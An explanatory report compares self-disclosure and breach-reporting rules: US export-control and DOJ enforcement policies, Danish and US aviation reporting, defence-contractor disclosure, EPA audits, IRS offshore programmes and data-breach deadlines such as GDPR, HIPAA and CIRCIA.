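Exyte's case surprised some lawyers. Its Shanghai subsidiary had helped to move 884 items, including flowmeters and pressure sensors, to a chipmaker on the Entity List, the US list of restricted buyers. The items were in the least controlled category, the subsidiary did not realise that transfers within China needed a licence, and Exyte disclosed the matter after investigating it. The $1.5 million fine was still more than half the value of the goods. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) views the fine more favourably, comparing it with a legal maximum of over $5 million.

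The best-known penalty from this period is the $300 million BIS imposed on Seagate affiliates in April 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. It is more than eight times Bosch's fine, but the difference doesn't measure the value of disclosure, because fines also depend on the value of the goods, the number of violations and how deliberate they were. A better comparison is with the penalty Bosch could have faced under the guidelines. If BIS had found the same exports without a disclosure, the base penalty could have reached about $72 million, or about $144 million if BIS considered the case egregious.

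Published cases overstate the average fine for disclosed violations. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that BIS has resolved nearly all past disclosures with warning letters or no action. Suppose companies disclose 100 violations, each involving $10 million of goods, and BIS fines five of them $5 million each. The average fine is then $5 million in the published cases but $250,000 across all disclosures. For a company that would be fined $10 million if caught, disclosing lowers the expected fine if the chance of being caught is above 2.5%. The hope of a warning letter may therefore encourage more companies to disclose than the threat of a doubled fine for staying silent.

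The record of companies that don't disclose is also skewed toward those that were fined. Companies that BIS never catches pay nothing and don't appear in the record, and those it catches but only warns attract little attention. Average published fines therefore overstate what companies can expect to pay, whether or not they disclose. A fair comparison would need the outcome of every disclosure and an estimate of how many violations BIS never finds.

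Either side of this calculation could soon change. The Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress that the President's 2026 budget called for 123% more funding for export enforcement. BIS also wants to extend the limitation period for bringing a case from five years to ten. If a hidden violation has a 4% chance of coming to light each year, the extension would raise its chance of coming to light within the period from about 18% to about 34%. But Troutman Pepper Locke reports that BIS lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff within about a year, which may make it slower to use the money well.

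### The Justice Department's policy of March 2026

BIS imposes civil fines for export violations, but the Justice Department can prosecute wilful ones as crimes, even if the company has disclosed them to BIS. Mondaq's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* warns that a report sent only to BIS does not count as disclosure to the Justice Department. A company that suspects an employee broke the rules on purpose may therefore need to report the same shipments to both agencies.

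On 10 March 2026, the Justice Department issued its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy, which covers all corporate crimes except certain antitrust offences. Under the policy, the department will decline to prosecute (a "declination") if a company discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time, and there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that reports in good faith but narrowly fails to qualify can usually get a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors bring no charges as long as the company keeps to certain terms. Its fine would be 50–75% below the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range.

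#### What counts as prompt

According to The Washington Times (2026), a company must report before the department becomes aware of the misconduct, before any imminent threat of a government investigation, and reasonably promptly after learning of it. The company must also have had no existing obligation to report. Read literally, that last condition could exclude an arms maker that already had to notify the State Department, even though that duty is to a different authority.

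"Reasonably prompt" has no fixed length, but the policy does set a deadline in one situation. If an employee complains internally and also goes to the government, the company can still qualify for a declination by reporting within 120 days of receiving the complaint. The company doesn't have to report first, which eases the race between employer and employee that American antitrust rewards have created. The deadline also gives the company a firm limit on its internal investigation.

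Two cases show how prosecutors have applied the standard. Bosch disclosed before finishing its internal investigation, and in June 2026 the National Security Division, which handles export crimes, issued its first declination under the new policy to the company. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) contrasts Bosch's case with that of Extreme Networks, a maker of networking equipment whose Russian subsidiary had supplied a weapons manufacturer.

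Extreme Networks received a whistleblower report in April 2022 and investigated. Several months later it received further allegations and reopened the investigation. In October 2022, a journalist contacted the company with new information, and it disclosed the matter days before the article appeared. Prosecutors decided that a disclosure made in anticipation of press coverage came too late for a declination. They credited the company's earlier efforts to investigate incomplete allegations and offered a non-prosecution agreement instead. The company paid about $976,000 in fines and forfeiture, plus a $1.53 million penalty to the Treasury, on sales of less than $500,000.

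The outcome seems to have depended more on the journalist than on how long the company took to disclose. The case doesn't show whether a disclosure six months after the first complaint would have been prompt enough if no article had been coming. It also doesn't show that the policy encourages disclosure, since Extreme Networks came forward more than three years before the policy existed. It does suggest that a company that only partly understands a problem is safer if it reports before it finishes investigating, as Bosch did.

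#### The dispute over export crimes

The National Security Division had always offered companies that disclosed violations less than other parts of the Department of Justice did, on the grounds that export crimes can harm national security. Its 2024 policy presumed a non-prosecution agreement for a company that met every condition, and left declinations to the division's discretion. On 30 March 2026, the department's *Reporting Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations of National Security Laws* confirmed that the new policy, which presumes a declination, also applied to export and sanctions crimes.

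In *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026) doubted that this would change much. The policy lets prosecutors withhold a declination because of the "nature and seriousness" of an offence but doesn't explain how they will judge it. Prosecutors could decide that almost every export crime is serious because it involves national security.

The division's record gave companies little guidance. In ten years it had reached only four public resolutions under its own policies. Two were declinations for organisations that were closer to victims than offenders, because their employees had defrauded them. The more typical cases, involving the software company SAP and the chemical company Unicat, ended in non-prosecution agreements, although the private equity firm that had recently bought Unicat received a declination. Fagell and colleagues described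 a circular problem in which companies would wait to see declinations in ordinary cases before disclosing, but prosecutors could not issue any until companies disclosed.

The Bosch declination two months later addressed part of this objection, because Bosch is an ordinary commercial exporter and its sales went to one of the most sensitive buyers. But one case doesn't establish a pattern, and Bosch still paid BIS about $36 million. Declinations may also be a poor guide to how often companies come forward. In March 2024, the head of the department's criminal division said published declinations were "just a fraction of the self-reports we are getting", according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication. Her remark concerned corporate crime in general, mostly foreign bribery.

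### How companies' lawyers weigh disclosure

Lawyers who favour disclosure point to the halved base penalty, the likelihood of a warning letter and the chance to avoid prosecution. Disclosure also lets a company ask permission to keep servicing goods that it exported illegally. If the company stays silent, employees, competitors or journalists may still tip off the authorities, and its decision not to disclose then counts against it. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99 Related Violations in China* (2026) advises companies to consider the potential benefits of disclosure carefully, but doesn't recommend it in every case.

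One argument against voluntary disclosure is that the outcome is uncertain. BIS alone decides how much weight a disclosure gets, other factors can outweigh it, and the regulations give the company no enforceable right to leniency. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says that the 2026 policy adds no significant new incentives and that disclosure still carries significant risk. The declination for Bosch and the agreement with Extreme Networks also left individuals open to prosecution, so the managers who must approve a disclosure may have the most to lose from it.

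Disclosing also creates new risks for the company. It must certify that its account is true to the best of its knowledge, and a false or misleading statement is a separate violation. Vinson & Elkins see a particular danger in the fast track, because the exporter has to decide for itself that no aggravating factor is present. If BIS later finds one, a short account may look like an attempt to hide it. A thorough investigation before disclosing can reduce this danger, but it takes time, and someone else could report the violation in the meantime.

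Winkler (2026), in *From Compliance Department To Counterintelligence Function*, objects to the whole arrangement. She argues that the government is handing companies a policing job that it cannot do at scale, and calls the choice between disclosure and full enforcement "a conscription notice". The government wants disclosures because companies can see their own shipments and customers far better than inspectors can. But it cannot compel disclosure through a voluntary scheme, and how harshly it penalises companies that disclose affects how much they report. Troutman Pepper Locke expect that if BIS penalises disclosers more aggressively, more companies will deal with violations internally without reporting them.

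## Before-and-after comparisons: aviation, contracts, pollution and offshore tax

BIS changed too much at once for its figures to show the effect of penalising people for not reporting. Aviation, defence contracts, pollution and offshore tax have longer records of people and firms reporting themselves under changing rules, although governments usually changed several things at once in those areas too.

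### Denmark's aviation law of 2001

Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers already had to report losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. A controller who had caused one risked a fine or a suspended licence, and controllers filed only about 15 reports a year. Sweden had about as much civil air traffic but far more reports. In 2000, the head of the Danish controllers' association explained on national television that her colleagues kept quiet because they feared punishment and exposure. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, tells this history in a Eurocontrol guide on the aviation safety site SKYbrary.

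Parliament unanimously passed a law in May 2001, and reporting under it began on 15 August. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and certified airports must report specified events and can be fined if they don't. In return, nobody may prosecute or discipline a person over an event they reported within 72 hours. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence.

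One person's report does not protect another. If a pilot reports a dangerous situation that a controller created, the controller has immunity only if they report it too. A controller who expects the pilot to report therefore has a strong reason to report it within three days. Cartel members face similar pressure, but here both people can get full protection regardless of who reports first.

| Reports | Before the law | After the law |
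|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation | About 15 a year | 40–50 a year, two years later |
| Pilots' reports of operational events | Voluntary scheme | Up by more than 75% |

Naviair warns against using the increase from 15 to 980, because the law required controllers to report many events that nobody had asked them to report before. Losses of separation were reportable both before and after the law, so the threefold increase in those reports is a fairer measure. The figure for pilots comes from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN aviation agency.

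The choice of starting year also matters. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the Danish aviation authority, describes how a freedom of information request forced the authority to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. If pilots' reports fell by the same proportion and had not recovered by 2001, then for every 100 reports in 1996 there would have been 50 just before the law and about 88 after it. The law would have reversed most of the decline caused by the loss of confidentiality, but would not have raised reporting above its 1996 level.

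Evidence from other countries also suggests that protecting reporters greatly affects how much they report. In 1998, an airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a vehicle was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, in the trade publication Flight International, cites Eurocontrol's figure that reports then fell by 50%. Dekker and Laursen found that reports increased hugely in every reporting system that became confidential, and that they dropped or almost stopped when courts threatened to expose the reporters.

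In the United States, controllers began reporting far more often under a new, entirely voluntary programme (Rosenkrans, 2012), so reporting can rise sharply without a legal duty. A duty alone can also fail, as it did in Denmark before 2001, when controllers had one and mostly ignored it. The Danish figures don't show whether the new fine for not reporting had any effect beyond that of the immunity. Part of the Danish increase may also have come from Naviair's letters to every controller and its long series of briefings, where staff asked whether they could trust the system.

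Christensen gives some evidence that the reports improved safety. In Danish private aviation, reported runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be, rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003 and then fell to 9 by 2006. The reports had shown that the problem lay mainly with leisure flights at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and the authority had started a campaign against it in autumn 2002. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. Reporting therefore did not decline in general, which makes it less likely that reported incursions fell because private pilots tired of reporting.

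### Ten days in the United States, 72 hours in Europe

In the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake must report it within ten days to qualify for the waiver of penalties. An early FAA form allowed only five days. According to NASA, the violation must also not raise doubts about the pilot's qualifications, and the FAA must not have found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

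A pilot who strays into restricted airspace often doesn't know whether a controller noticed. The ten-day reporting deadline may pass before the FAA gets in touch, so the pilot has to decide whether to report without knowing. Reporting takes little effort and can protect the pilot from a penalty if the controller did notice. If pilots could wait for a letter from the FAA before filing, the penalty waiver would prompt few reports of events that the authorities had missed.

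However, a deadline that runs from the event also excludes pilots who didn't notice what they had done. According to *Time to file a NASA report*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the FAA once required proof that the pilot had filed within ten days of the flight. It later also accepted filing within ten days of when the pilot learned, or should have learned, of the violation. No comparison of reports before and after that change seems to exist, so it is unknown how many pilots it helped or how many used it to delay filing.

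The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, also uses a discovery rule, with reports due in stages. Staff must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of an event, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority the preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, the final results within three months.

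Denmark can't provide a before-and-after test of the regulation, because an earlier EU directive had already made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. Denmark implemented the directive in July 2005, when its own law was nearly four years old.

### Whether protection excuses negligence

The argument for non-punitive reporting is that punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes. The Eurocontrol guide gives the example of a mechanic who installs a part wrongly because the maintenance manual is confusing. If the mechanic reports the mistake and is punished, the manual stays in use and other mechanics learn not to report their mistakes. An aviation authority that wants to fix the manual has to hear about the problem from someone who made the mistake.

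Critics complain that a careless controller can escape any sanction by filing a report. If two aircraft missed each other only by luck, a passenger might reasonably want someone held accountable. Naviair concedes that its system can look like a general amnesty. Eurocontrol rejects a complete "no-blame" culture, partly because staff would not find it credible if saboteurs and drunk colleagues went unpunished.

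Denmark answers the complaint with the list of exclusions and by letting employers act to keep people safe. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that investigators may tell managers a reporter's name if the report shows diminished competence, gross negligence or substance abuse. Managers can then retrain the controller or remove them from duty, as long as they do so for safety and not as punishment, though a controller who loses their job may still see it as punishment.

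The exclusions also mean that people have to report before they know whether they are protected. To separate honest mistakes from culpable ones, Eurocontrol recommends a substitution test, in which investigators consider whether another person in the same position would probably have had the same outcome. It advises them to do this near the end of an investigation, once they know the causes. But people in Denmark have only 72 hours to report, so they have to guess how someone will judge their conduct weeks later.

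Excluding accidents also means that people get immunity for a mistake if the aircraft miss each other but not if they collide, so the law protects them least after the most harmful events. Naviair expected the ultimate test of any such system to be a disaster with loss of life.

### From voluntary disclosure to a duty for US contractors

From July 1986, the US Defense Department let contractors voluntarily disclose their own suspected fraud. A contractor that did so could usually investigate itself first and expect to pay less than the triple damages that the False Claims Act allows. The department also postponed any suspension from government work until the disclosure had been investigated. To qualify, the contractor had to come forward before it knew the government was about to find out.

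Take-up was modest. GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996), an audit for Congress, counted 325 disclosures by 138 contractors up to September 1994. Of these, 222 came from 48 of the 100 largest contractors. Only 90 of the Defense Department's more than 32,000 other contractors made a disclosure. The yearly total peaked at 58 in fiscal 1988, fell to 25 in 1994 and was below ten by 2008.

*The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program* (Miller, 2012) describes how a duty to disclose replaced the voluntary programme. Brian Miller (not the economist who studied cartels) was then inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had found that its contractors rarely reported themselves voluntarily. In 2004 it drafted a contract clause that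 required them to, and two years later it was pleased with the results. Officials then proposed a similar duty for all federal contractors, and Congress ordered one in June 2008.

The rule took effect on 12 December 2008. A contractor must disclose credible evidence of certain federal crimes, such as fraud or bribery, or of a violation of the False Claims Act. The disclosure must be "timely", but the rule sets no number of days. If one of the contractor's senior people knowingly fails to disclose such a violation, or a significant overpayment, the government can suspend the contractor or debar it, which means refusing it new contracts, generally for up to three years. This risk lasts until three years after the final payment on the contract.

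Debarment can make silence expensive for a contractor even if detection is unlikely. Suppose a contractor makes $25 million a year in profit from federal work and discovers that it has overcharged the government by $2 million. If it discloses, it repays the $2 million. If it stays silent and the government finds out, it repays the money and is debarred for three years, losing $77 million in total. Disclosing is cheaper on average if the chance of detection is above 2.6%. This assumes that the government would debar the contractor. An agency that depends on a supplier may not want to, and agency heads can make exceptions for compelling reasons.

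| | Voluntary programme | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosures to the Defense Department | 58 in the peak year, 25 in 1994, fewer than 10 a year by 2008 | 56 in about the first eight months |
| Common types | Charging costs to the wrong contract, supplying a different product from the one ordered | Mischarged labour, timecard fraud, overpayments |
| Money recovered | About $215 million by September 1994, after a correction by GAO | More than $200 million in the first decade |

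Government Executive's *Contractor reports of violations flowing into Defense IG's office* (2009) gives the early count under the duty, which would amount to about 84 disclosures to the department a year. This is more than eight times the rate just before the rule, but only 45% above the peak of the voluntary programme. Disclosures under that programme also surged at first and then fell, so eight months is too short to judge the duty.

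Several changes besides the threat of debarment could have increased disclosures. The rule covered contracts for up to three years after final payment, so contractors may have reported a backlog of old cases. It required many larger contractors to set up compliance programmes, which would have helped them find more violations. It also extended disclosure to significant overpayments, which need not involve wrongdoing. The Justice Department had launched a task force on contract fraud in 2006, so contractors may also have thought detection more likely.

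Whistleblower lawsuits may have contributed to the earlier decline in voluntary disclosures. In 1986, Congress let people who sue on the government's behalf keep a larger share of any settlement. These lawsuits then rose steadily while voluntary disclosures fell. Some contractors told the Defense Department that the lawsuits made internal investigations riskier, as antitrust rewards do. But GAO found no data to explain the decline, and only 4 of the 129 disclosures whose cases had closed involved one of these lawsuits.

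#### More reports, but perhaps not more money

Most disclosures in the first months of the duty led only to billing corrections or other administrative action, and the inspector general referred fewer than ten to investigators. Under the voluntary programme, the department routinely sent every disclosure to a criminal investigative agency to check, so those referrals don't show that the violations were worse. Of the programme's 129 closed cases, 52 produced no money and another 29 produced less than $100,000 each.

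Contractors returned $200 million in the first decade of the duty, according to Capaccio's *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste*. That is about $20 million a year, compared with about $26 million a year under the voluntary programme up to 1994. The older total had been $290 million, but GAO objected that $75 million of it was money the contractor had billed too early and later received in full. The two totals may count settlements differently, and neither is adjusted for inflation or for how much the department spent. There is no evidence here that the duty recovered more money, although it brought in more reports than the voluntary programme did in its last years.

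The GSA received 59 disclosures between December 2008 and May 2012 and recovered over $3.4 million. Miller's office had referred only one to the Justice Department for litigation, and none for suspension or debarment. He used this record to reassure contractors that disclosure was in their interest, but it doesn't show how the government treated those that didn't disclose.

Some contractors that disclose still pay heavily. In December 2012, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada reported possible overpayments after a preliminary inquiry. It later identified $6 million of them in a fuller report. Criminal investigators and auditors examined the case. In February 2017, more than four years after its first report, the company agreed to pay $14.7 million, about two and a half times the amount it had identified.

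Slow cases may discourage disclosure too. Under the voluntary programme, closed cases took 2.8 years on average, and government investigators accounted for about half of that time. A contractor that must disclose quickly may then wait years to learn what the disclosure will cost.

### Who discloses pollution, and what happens next

The EPA's Audit Policy is still voluntary, so the evidence about it mostly compares firms that disclosed violations with firms that did not. The EPA introduced the policy in 1995 with a disclosure deadline of ten days from discovery, and extended the deadline to 21 days in 2000 because firms found ten days too short. Researchers have focused more on which firms disclose violations than on the effect of the extra 11 days.

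*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, such as an inspection. They were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that hazardous-waste facilities were more likely to disclose if they were inspected frequently. Both findings fit the reporting inequality. But inspections can also alert managers to violations they had missed, so greater knowledge, as well as fear, may explain why firms disclose more.

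Stafford also found that facilities which disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards. This could encourage firms to disclose minor violations as a distraction, as Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned. Their later study, *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations firms disclosed under the policy were typically minor compared with those EPA found itself, and often concerned paperwork. EPA may therefore learn little about serious pollution from a high number of disclosures.

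*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) tested whether regulators were right to inspect self-reporting facilities less. It too found that regulators moved inspections away from these facilities. The facilities then improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests that most were not disclosing to distract regulators. The environmental result is more persuasive, because fewer inspections can reduce recorded violations even when compliance has not improved.

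Something other than disclosure may have caused the improvement. A company that hires a better environmental manager may start both disclosing violations and preventing them. In that case, a disclosure helps EPA choose whom to inspect, but forcing another company to disclose would not make it cleaner. The studies more strongly support treating voluntary reports as a sign of good management than making reporting compulsory.

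#### When firms must report their own emissions

Compulsory data have a different weakness, because a polluter can meet the deadline with a false number. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. They compared the plants' figures with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large reductions plants had reported. They also checked the figures' first digits. In many natural data sets, about 30% of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, while invented figures often depart from this pattern. The plants' figures for lead and nitric acid looked suspicious on this test.

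Local governments also monitor air quality under federal rules and face consequences if it is poor. Many monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that the air near these monitors was cleaner on the days they ran. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, looked for monitors that stopped working when local officials expected bad air. It tested more than 1,300 monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

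In these cases, officials could file every required reading on time and still mislead the regulator. Penalizing late or missing reports would not have revealed any of the polluted days between scheduled readings. Satellites and independent monitors were better at detecting such pollution. In a field experiment in India, auditors reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them.

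### Offshore tax: a higher price at each round

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran a series of programmes for taxpayers who had hidden money abroad. Those who joined paid their back taxes with interest, some smaller penalties, and a share of the highest balance their accounts had reached. The IRS raised this share with each new programme.

| Round | Share of highest balance | Cost for a $1 million balance | Participants |
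|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20% | $200,000 | About 15,000 |
| 2011 | 25% | $250,000 | About 18,000 |
| From 2012 | 27.5% | $275,000 | About 23,000 from 2012 to 2018, at either rate |
| From 2014, customers of publicly named banks | 50% | $500,000 | Included above |

In *IRS to end offshore voluntary disclosure program* (2018), the IRS reported that more than 56,000 taxpayers had taken part since 2009 and paid $11.1 billion in taxes, interest and penalties, but that only 600 came forward in 2017.

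Each increase in the penalty for joining made silence more attractive to someone whose risk of detection stayed the same, which is a reason to doubt that the increases produced these numbers. The law allowed a penalty of up to half the balance for wilfully failing to report an account in a given year. Leaving aside the taxes owed, a person with $1 million who expected one such penalty if caught would save money on average by joining when the chance of detection was above 40% in 2009, 50% in 2011 or 55% from 2012. The IRS could charge the penalty for several years, which would lower all three figures, but they would still rise from one round to the next.

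An announced penalty increase can lead people to come forward before it takes effect, as any late charge can. But the IRS presented the 2009 offer as a limited opportunity, and taxpayers could not know that another would follow with a 25% penalty. They had a reason to hurry if they expected a worse offer or none, but less reason if they came to expect repeated offers.

The chance of detection was rising at the same time. In February 2009, a month before the first programme opened, the Swiss bank UBS agreed to pay $780 million and identify some of its American customers. In August, it agreed to a process for handing over details of about 4,450 accounts. Congress passed a law in 2010 that pressed foreign banks to report their American customers, and from 2013 dozens of other Swiss banks gave information to the Justice Department in return for not being prosecuted. Participation grew between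 2009 and 2011 even though the penalty had risen. This growth is easier to explain by fear that banks would hand over customers' data than by the higher penalty, though publicity and missed deadlines may also have contributed.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare people who faced the same penalty but whose banks had handed over different information. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used tax records to study the campaign as a whole. They estimate that it led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth around $100 billion in total, and added $0.6–1.2 billion a year in tax revenue. Most of these people began reporting their accounts without using the disclosure programmes or admitting that they had hidden them.

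These quiet disclosures are a problem for an escalating penalty. Each increase made it more expensive to confess to past violations, while someone who simply started reporting correctly still paid nothing for past years unless the IRS noticed. The government gained the future tax but lost the penalties and information about which banks and advisers had helped.

The fall in participation after 2011 is also hard to interpret. In 2014, the IRS expanded a cheaper route for people who had not broken the law wilfully. American residents paid 5% of their balance, and people living abroad paid nothing. About 65,000 taxpayers had used this route by 2018, some of whom might otherwise have joined the main programme. There were also fewer hidden accounts left to disclose.

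The 50% rate introduced in 2014 tied the penalty to the risk of detection. It applied if, before a customer came forward, the authorities had publicly named the customer's bank as under investigation or as cooperating with an investigation. Customers of other banks could still pay 27.5%, but they could not know when the authorities would name their bank.

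## Fixed deadlines for data breaches and cyber incidents

Data-breach laws set deadlines in hours or days, whereas the IRS let taxpayers confess at any time while a programme was open. The organisations these laws cover are often victims of a crime. A hospital that criminals have hacked may owe no fine for the attack, so the offer of a reduced fine gives it little reason to report. Legislators have therefore made reporting mandatory, with penalties for missing the deadline.

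### How the main clocks start and stop

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must notify its privacy regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* notes that the duty does not apply if the breach is unlikely to create a risk for individuals. In their guidance, European regulators consider an organisation aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation can investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin, and can then send the regulator information in stages.

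The US health-privacy law, HIPAA, gives a hospital up to 60 calendar days after discovering a data breach to notify the affected patients. If there are at least 500 of them, the hospital must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) by the same deadline. The 60 days start on the first day the hospital knows of the incident or reasonably should have known.

For companies listed on US stock exchanges, the deadline starts running later. They have four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company could postpone the deadline by putting off that decision, so the rule also requires it to decide without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

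Two newer EU laws use staged reports. The NIS2 directive requires operators of important services, such as energy, transport and health, to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning must state whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. A fuller notice with a first assessment of the damage is due within 72 hours, and a final report on the cause is due a month after that. The Cyber Resilience Act sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for makers of software and connected devices to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available.

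The table applies these deadlines to a ransomware attack discovered on Friday 23 April 2021. Several of the rules did not exist then, and no single organisation would be subject to all of them.

| Rule | What starts the clock | First notice due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness of the incident | 24 April | Fuller notice by 26 April, then a final report |
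| GDPR | Awareness of a personal data breach | 26 April | In stages |
| HIPAA | Discovery, or when the organisation should have known | 22 June | Supplements as facts emerge |
| US securities rule | The company's decision that the incident is material | 30 August, if it decides on 24 August | Amended filing |

The first notice of the same attack can therefore come after one day or after four months. Most of that difference comes from which event starts the deadline, not from the deadline's length.

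### What changed in 2026

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline is still in force but may soon be longer. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They support a 96-hour deadline and want organisations to notify regulators only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to individuals, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (*Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Each country would also set up one place to file reports under different EU laws. The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position, and EU leaders aim to finish the package by the end of 2027.

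The extra day may matter less than the new threshold. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the longer deadline to make "very little difference for most companies", because first reports are necessarily high-level under either deadline. The threshold could remove many reports. If 300 of 1,000 reported breaches are high-risk, the count would fall by 70% even if the number of breaches stayed the same. Comparing report counts before and after the change would then not show the effect of the 96-hour deadline.

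The US rule for critical infrastructure is also unfinished. Congress ordered it in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a draft in April 2024. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

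Under the CIRCIA rule, covered companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. According to Poireault (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine, the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, and CISA would enforce it through subpoenas and the courts. A company that files late but before receiving a subpoena may therefore face little direct penalty.

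### How late notices are in practice

A deadline has little effect if organisations routinely miss it. The best evidence on how often they do comes from an audit of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's welfare payments and Medicare. Australian law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach, after which it must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. The Australian National Audit Office found that in the financial years 2018–19 to 2024–25, the agency sent 117 of its 165 notices to the regulator (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of the incident.

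Much of the delay came before the agency had decided whether it had to report. Of 170 confirmed breaches between July 2019 and June 2025, it assessed only 46 within 30 days and took longer over 123. The remaining record had an impossible date. Part of the problem was volume. In three years, staff identified 20,648 potential privacy incidents, or about 19 a day. They confirmed 6,042 of them, and only 144, or about one in every 143 potential incidents, were serious enough to report to the regulator.

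The agency also set itself targets of three business days after assessment for telling the regulator and ten for telling the people affected.

| Financial year | Breaches | Late to the regulator | Late to the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023–24 | 89 | 82 | 43 |
| 2024–25 | 49 | 42 | 36 |
| First quarter of 2025–26 | 13 | At most 4 | 1 |

In 2024–25, the agency missed most of its targets narrowly, with 37 of the 49 notices reaching the regulator between three and ten business days after assessment. The Australian National Audit Office also found that the agency met the 30-day limit that year, after missing it in the previous two years. For the last quarter, the audit gives both "4" and "8%" for notices late to the regulator, but 8% of 13 would be one.

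The agency improved without a shorter deadline. In September 2023, its internal auditors found that it was missing the 30-day limit and recommended a central register of suspected breaches. A month later, the agency reported that it had acted on the recommendation. In June 2025, it started a mailing service for breach notices. Better tracking and more capacity could explain the change, but the last quarter covers only 13 breaches, and staff may have worked faster because they knew auditors were watching.

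The record is unusually useful because it includes every breach the agency reported. Most other published delays come from cases that regulators chose to punish, so they don't show how often companies report on time. In 2021, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days after the 72-hour deadline. The company had known of the breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February. The Irish regulator fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020, although Twitter's Irish company had reported a breach within a day or so of hearing about it. Its American parent had been slow to pass on the news, and the regulator decided that the Irish company should have known several days earlier.

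American health cases have the same limitation. Nixon Peabody (2025) describes how Syracuse ASC, a surgery provider hit by ransomware, missed the 60-day limit for notifying both patients and HHS. HHS had reached 14 ransomware settlements by July 2025 and 21 a year later. These are a small and selected share of breaches, since health organisations report hundreds of large ones a year.

### The OSF Healthcare settlement

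On 23 April 2021, OSF Healthcare, which runs hospitals and clinics in Illinois and Michigan, found a ransom note and files infected with ransomware on its systems. According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement*, OSF's investigation established on 24 August that the attackers had stolen health information about 53,907 patients, and OSF notified the patients and HHS on 1 October.

OSF sent the notice 161 days after it discovered the breach and 38 days after its investigation ended. It would have met the 60-day limit if the count had started at the end of the investigation. But the count started at discovery, so the notice was due on 22 June and was 101 days late. It would still have been 63 days late if OSF had notified everyone on the day its investigation ended.

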